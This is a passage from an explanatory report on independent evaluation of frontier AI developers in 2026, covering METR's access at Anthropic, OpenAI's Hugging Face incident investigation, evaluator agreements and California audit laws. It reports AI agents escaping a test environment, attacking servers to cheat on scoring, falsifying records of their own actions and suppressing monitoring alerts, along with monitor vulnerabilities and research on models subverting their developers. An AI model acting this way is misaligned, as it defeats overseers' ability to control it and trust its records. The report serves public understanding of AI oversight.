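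METR tried building its own case in a pilot with four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

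But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This creates the same problem as private testing on Chatbot Arena, since a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. Participants could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions.

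METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design and its own judgement during the pilot. It contested few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions. These concessions are small if METR has described them correctly, but it made them without the companies having to threaten anyone.

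### The fight over publication, and the October terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said much the same days later. Yet both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

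Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole texts. OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than it looks, because a company can control much of a report by deciding what counts as confidential. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

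The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. The fear has some basis, since METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But some of the proposed protections would make evaluators worse at their job. One was to have company employees watch the embedded teams, which could discourage staff from speaking freely. Another was to bar evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time, which would hurt their work because evaluators who see several companies can recognise when one does something unusual.

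Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the six METR staff can use internal systems roughly equivalent to those used by Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

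Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture are exceptions, but reports differ on what that means. According to CNA's story, this information is off limits to METR. An earlier version, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the first two and only "certain" architecture details as information that Anthropic may redact from publications. The difference matters most for architecture. METR's 2025 checklist included whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between the words it wrote, because such a model could reason in ways that its chain of thought doesn't show. An evaluator who can't see the architecture has to rely on the company's answer.

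METR is the only evaluator with the highest of three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee on a risk team sees | Much the same as the second level | METR |

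SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. A trial period is reasonable for sensitive material, but it means a company decides whether to expand an evaluator's role just after reading what the evaluator wrote about it. Anthropic also described its work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as at an early stage, with more limited rights than METR's, despite the plan in September for near-employee access.

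### What METR stands to lose

METR solicits donations and takes no payment from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. By contrast, Anthropic is paying Faculty, according to the headline of an earlier article that Stan (2026) links to in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. According to the same headline, the company itself says this isn't how it should work.

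If METR upset Anthropic, it would therefore lose access to unreleased models and internal data rather than a fee, which is what the auditors in Gujarat stood to lose under the old system. This threat has become more serious as testing from outside gets harder, because an evaluator whose own tests are becoming less informative has more reason to protect its access to the developer's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that bear on AI research are getting harder to measure.

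Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions, but operational independence is harder for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its tokens.

Anthropic also chose METR. It could have picked an evaluator with less expertise or milder opinions, and METR's criticism in May suggests that Anthropic didn't choose it for being agreeable. But the public can't rely on the next company, or the next management, to make as good a choice. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

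Anthropic also depends on METR to some extent. It had promised stronger outside assessment, signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would be embarrassing for Anthropic if METR walked out and explained why. This is METR's strongest sanction, but METR can use it only once and would then lose its ability to see anything else.

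### Resident bank examiners and a team of six

Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to US bank regulators' practice of stationing permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about the daily work, since both kinds of examiner sit inside the institution, read internal documents and learn over months how it really makes decisions. A week-long visit is too short to learn this.

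But a resident bank examiner works for a public authority. The bank can't choose her employer, withhold a category of records from her as commercially sensitive, or end the arrangement. If she finds a serious problem, her agency can order the bank to fix it and punish a refusal. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts. In Gujarat, honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at factories that had reason to fear the regulator.

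METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that its findings can reach governments, customers and other researchers straight away, though with redactions. Bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential by law, and the public usually learns of their findings only after a bank has failed, if at all.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he expects that no press release will mention what they miss. In the same article, security specialist John Strand called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

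Krell is right about full coverage. Six people working full time supply 72 person-months a year, and Stein and colleagues estimate that each model needs 40–400, so the team could cover one or two models a year at best. If METR still has 21 to 50 staff, six people are also about 12–29% of them, so METR couldn't easily send more or do the same at several companies.

A small team can still answer a specific question well. The main assessment METR published in November took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six people could do roughly eleven studies of that size in a year, but they would have to choose the right questions. The employees who are now free to talk to them could help with that.

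### What METR found by November

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work was separate from the October arrangement and had begun well before it. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and about fifteen interviews with staff.

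This time METR built the case itself. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared how fast the company's models' scores had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. The lower ratio may mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

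*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most but not all of the METR staff on the project judged a doubling likely. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which is consistent with its criticism of the survey in May.

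Inside access raised the headline number only a little. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The old estimate is well within METR's margin of error. But the blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could attribute the change to a single jump, with no lasting increase in pace, and that the unreleased models rule this out. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If so, the finding is more credible, because METR wasn't trying to confirm what it already believed.

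METR also learned how Anthropic's public reporting differed from its private reporting. The company's August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was more hesitant and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it, which no test of a public model could have revealed.

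In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Cotra went further and said that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" by November.

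Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents, a much broader right than it has under the October terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

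His safety argument is plausible, since information that helps competitors speed up could increase the danger METR was studying. But it supports the same redactions a company would want for commercial reasons, so an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular one. The only real check would be a review by a second evaluator with the same access, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

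The assessment was also an easy test of Anthropic's tolerance for bad news. Amodei had already warned that AI was speeding up AI research, and investors in a company about to go public may welcome news that its products are improving twice as fast. METR's remark about the early-warning threshold was less convenient for Anthropic, but the company allowed it to be published.

The six embedded staff seem to have published nothing of their own by late November. METR has promised a report on the scope, access and limitations of their work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Until it appears, outsiders cannot judge whether the narrower redaction rights leave more of the evidence unredacted.

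## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI, August to November 2026

OpenAI also let METR's staff into its offices in 2026, partly to investigate an attack by its own AI agents. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. A month earlier, METR had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had conducted under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI showed outsiders far more of its internal records for the Hugging Face investigation, but it could still remove any non-public information from their report.

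### Six days on site

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but that the company invited them back twice in August, so they spent six days there in all. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

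OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems, though they could ask for more data. They also couldn't experiment on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had restricted access to it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

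The investigators established that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test, so that the agents could cheat. The agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face could tell from its own records that someone had broken in, but OpenAI held the best evidence of the motive, which was the agents' written reasoning.

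The return visits improved the evidence. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. These showed that more than 90% of the board's established users had joined the attack.

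The investigators also checked whether the data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this method wherever two sets of records should match, although it would fail if a developer removed the same episode from both.

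Even an honest developer may hand over unreliable records, because the system under investigation may have altered them. Agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank a provider's logs above a system's own account of what it did, but this assumes the system can't tamper with the logs.

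OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because perhaps 30–40% of the tasks could not be completed in the permitted way, which gave the agents a reason to cheat. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned remedies would help. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the next few days. That end date is reasonable for a study of the attack, but it excluded events that may be better evidence of OpenAI's ability to control its agents.

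METR had proposed a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind.

### AI agents that read for the investigators

Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read. If they averaged only a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to get through all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

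The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR says had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but both the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to interpret, so they often had to accept the agents' claims unchecked. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or "really hard to understand".

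About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators risked the correlated errors that arise when an AI auditor resembles the system it examines. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other attackers had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

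As a precaution, the investigators could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model. OpenAI would be reluctant to let a competitor's system read its most sensitive records, but the investigators could run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's computers. They could also give the analysis agents some transcripts that people had already read closely, and count what the agents missed.

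METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI help, and the reading time supports this. The numbers of agents and messages are probably the most reliable findings, because a second team with the same data could recount them. The account of the agents' motives depends more on which passages the analysis agents selected for the investigators.

### What OpenAI could keep back

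The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. One of the noted gaps concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which matters little for establishing what happened in July but a good deal for judging whether it could happen again.

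METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this worry affected the drafting and the negotiations over redactions. It stands by its conclusions, as it did after its pilot with four companies in the spring.

OpenAI imposed stricter terms on a second project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says they had deep access to code and documents and could speak to some technical staff, but always had an escort. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not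 free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public has to trust OpenAI about the repairs. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face case, because details of a weak monitoring system could help someone evade it.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack.

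OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, the company says that they did so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

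The three dispute this explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had repeatedly warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

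The two sides seem to agree that work with an outside group was part of the case against at least one of the three employees, since OpenAI claims the mishandling went *beyond* that work. They disagree about whether the employees broke reasonable rules or OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and may have legal reasons not to. The employees know their own conduct but not necessarily what the company's investigation found. METR, which might know something about the communications, declined to comment.

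Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outsider. If a quarter of the relevant staff know about a problem that isn't in the documents, interviewing nine of them at random would give about a 92% chance of reaching at least one who knows. But if only one in five of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about the problem drops to about 37%.

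After their dismissal, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the letter in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A clear rule would help even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can avoid repeating it only by saying less than the rules allow.

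### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model, and Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones describe all four agreements. A dash in the table marks a term that neither gives.

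| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | What do a model's internals show about problems during training? | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's own checks miss in its largest reinforcement-learning run? | What do OpenAI's alignment tests miss? |
| Access | Selected models, with relevant code, training data and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves in advance |
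| Contact with staff | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | — | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Four months | — | — | — |
| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's usual policy | — |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Will publish some findings | — | — |

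Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Within the chosen run, METR is to set its own priorities and choose which experiments to run. OpenAI also expected METR to test the company's monitoring system again, but had reached only a preliminary agreement on this.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim would be hard to test from outside, because the test requires records of how OpenAI's own staff have used the models. Apollo can see only information about the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.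 OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo had not said when its four-month assessment would begin.

Goodfire's role resembles consulting more than auditing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might receive another such offer, which gives it a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI whether or not OpenAI pays for the current work. Goodfire may still make the models safer, since OpenAI's researchers can act on its findings directly, but readers have less reason to treat its publications as an independent check.

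### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo may not publish information based on its conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that her team ignored a monitoring alert for two weeks. Apollo could search the records for the alert and the date of the first response, and publish what it found. If the records didn't settle the matter, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for one and hadn't received it, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

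The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong or have a grudge, and it's easier to hold OpenAI to a formal statement than to an anonymous remark. It also improves on the summer's monitoring pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't say that OpenAI had removed something. But interviews are most valuable for learning what nobody wrote down, and Apollo can publish that only with OpenAI's help. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused can't tell whether the employee was mistaken, the information was secret or the company was embarrassed.

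Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. If only three of the employees Apollo may speak to knew about the alert, OpenAI could probably guess who had mentioned it. This would matter less if staff were sure they could speak to evaluators without risking their jobs, but the October dismissals have made that harder to believe.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem that her managers have ignored is unlikely to accept that condition.

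### Short of employee-level access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November announcement offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, model versions and training data. It presents the agreements as supporting OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, doesn't mention Altman's promise.

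Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss a problem long before anyone writes a report about it. METR's team at Anthropic has wider access to systems and staff.

The approved lists can mislead an evaluator even if OpenAI draws them up in good faith. The company would naturally choose the people responsible for the work under review, who know the most about it but also have a reason to defend it. People in neighbouring teams, who may have noticed a fault they didn't cause, are less likely to be on the list. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect against blind spots, but an evaluator who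 speaks only to people OpenAI selects may share those blind spots.

Mother Jones also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so it isn't neutral, but it cites OpenAI's own documents, including a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Apollo also believes that a truly independent assessment requires an employee's access, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Both accepted less, presumably because they thought limited access was better than none.

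OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, and starting with a limited trial is sensible when outsiders handle valuable secrets. A narrow question also suits a small team. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the company offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem fair. The evaluators have much more access to models and training records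 than most outside evaluators had in 2025, but far less access than an employee has to staff and internal communications, where they would learn about things that OpenAI hadn't thought to show them.

### California's demand for documents

OpenAI decides what its evaluators may see, but a court can order it to disclose more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

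On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four agreements, Bonta sued the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges at least 80 incidents and says OpenAI has obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the incidents and will continue to engage constructively with the attorney general.

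If the case goes ahead, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The state could ask for the internal messages that the four evaluators can't see. It could also question employees OpenAI wouldn't have put on an approved list, and use their testimony without the company's attestation. OpenAI would have less power to limit the inquiry to particular models or periods, although it could argue that some requests were irrelevant or too broad.

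A lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a technology that changes within months. OpenAI can withhold legally privileged documents and ask the judge to keep trade secrets from the public, and a settlement could end the case before much evidence came out. The state's lawyers also need to know what to ask for, because a request for "all safety records" might produce millions of pages. Someone would then have to recognise the important ones, as METR's investigators had to with the transcripts. The attorney general can hire experts, but only from the same small pool that other overseers hire from.

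The lawsuit may also discourage companies from admitting problems. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers might conclude that publishing less would give a state less to use against them, much as New York employers feared that a published audit would help someone sue them. But OpenAI's defence also relies on what it has published, including the report by the outside investigators. Even before the lawsuit, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

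California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct in question. Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted this, OpenAI would need an outside overseer to continue that work, which would give evaluators much more power to negotiate their access. The court would still have to decide who counted as independent and how much OpenAI had to show them.

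## US laws and agreements that create a market for AI auditors

A lawsuit can uncover what a developer did, but only after something has gone wrong. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws meant to make outside audits routine. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. California doesn't require audits, but it will keep a register of AI auditors and give an official designation to those that demonstrate expertise.

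California's legislators had tried to require audits before. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists four recent bills that lost an audit requirement in the legislature, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. In a letter opposing one of the new laws, business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked full standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field without settled criteria, although they want more audits and the business groups want to avoid them.

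The problem is partly circular, because few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. California is organising the supply of auditors first, while Illinois has already created demand for them. The Illinois law leaves roughly a year and a half for the expertise to develop, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

### California's register of auditors

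From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California. To register, an auditor must send the Government Operations Agency its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure. It may remove trade secrets from the procedure. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor itself must ensure that its staff have the necessary skills. The agency may adopt further standards of competence, but the law doesn't require it to examine auditors or their staff.

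The register covers audits of the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Earlier drafts of the companion law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defined audits as assessments of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Those audits would have required more expertise. An auditor of controls can confirm that a company ran the biological-weapons test its procedure requires and that the right manager approved the result. An auditor of the system would also need to know whether the test could have detected the danger.

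Accountants have long experience of auditing controls and following independence rules, and AB 1405 makes it easy for them to enter the market. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. An accounting licence doesn't show that someone understands language models, but the profession's code requires competence, so an honest firm without that knowledge would have to hire specialists or turn the work down.

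AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a report that includes what she did not assess and any important gaps in her access, but it doesn't require the client to publish the report. A company could advertise that a registered auditor had checked its controls without disclosing the gaps.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration if it doesn't fix the violation when given the chance, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Missing a flaw isn't in itself a violation. The agency's investigations start with reports of misconduct, much as New York's did for hiring tools, but the public may never see the audits, and the client has little reason to complain that an audit was too lenient. The people most likely to report careless work are therefore the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

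### California's designated verifiers

By January 2028, SB 813 also requires the same agency to develop and publish criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. An IVO could therefore lose its designation for missing an obvious flaw.

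No company has to hire an IVO. One that does may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so California has kept the "auditee pays" arrangement. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report what it found at particular companies.

Writing good criteria takes expertise that the agency may not have. An earlier draft gave the job to a new seven-member commission, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field. The final law requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know a lot about how the systems fail, and they may notice when a competitor argues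 for a rule that suits only itself, but they are less likely to object to a rule that makes audits easier for all their companies.

Earlier drafts also gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. In one, a developer could use a certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

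The change removes much of the incentive to hire a verifier, but it may improve the audits that companies do buy. As an invented example, suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits. If any valid certificate would defeat half the claims, the cheapest one saves $50 million and a deeper audit saves no more. If the court instead considers how thorough the audit was, a shallow one might save $5 million and a deep one $20 million, which gives the developer a reason to pay for depth. This works only if courts can tell a deep audit from a shallow one.

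California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring evaluators would create demand for them, which the two new laws do not do.

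### The yearly audit in Illinois

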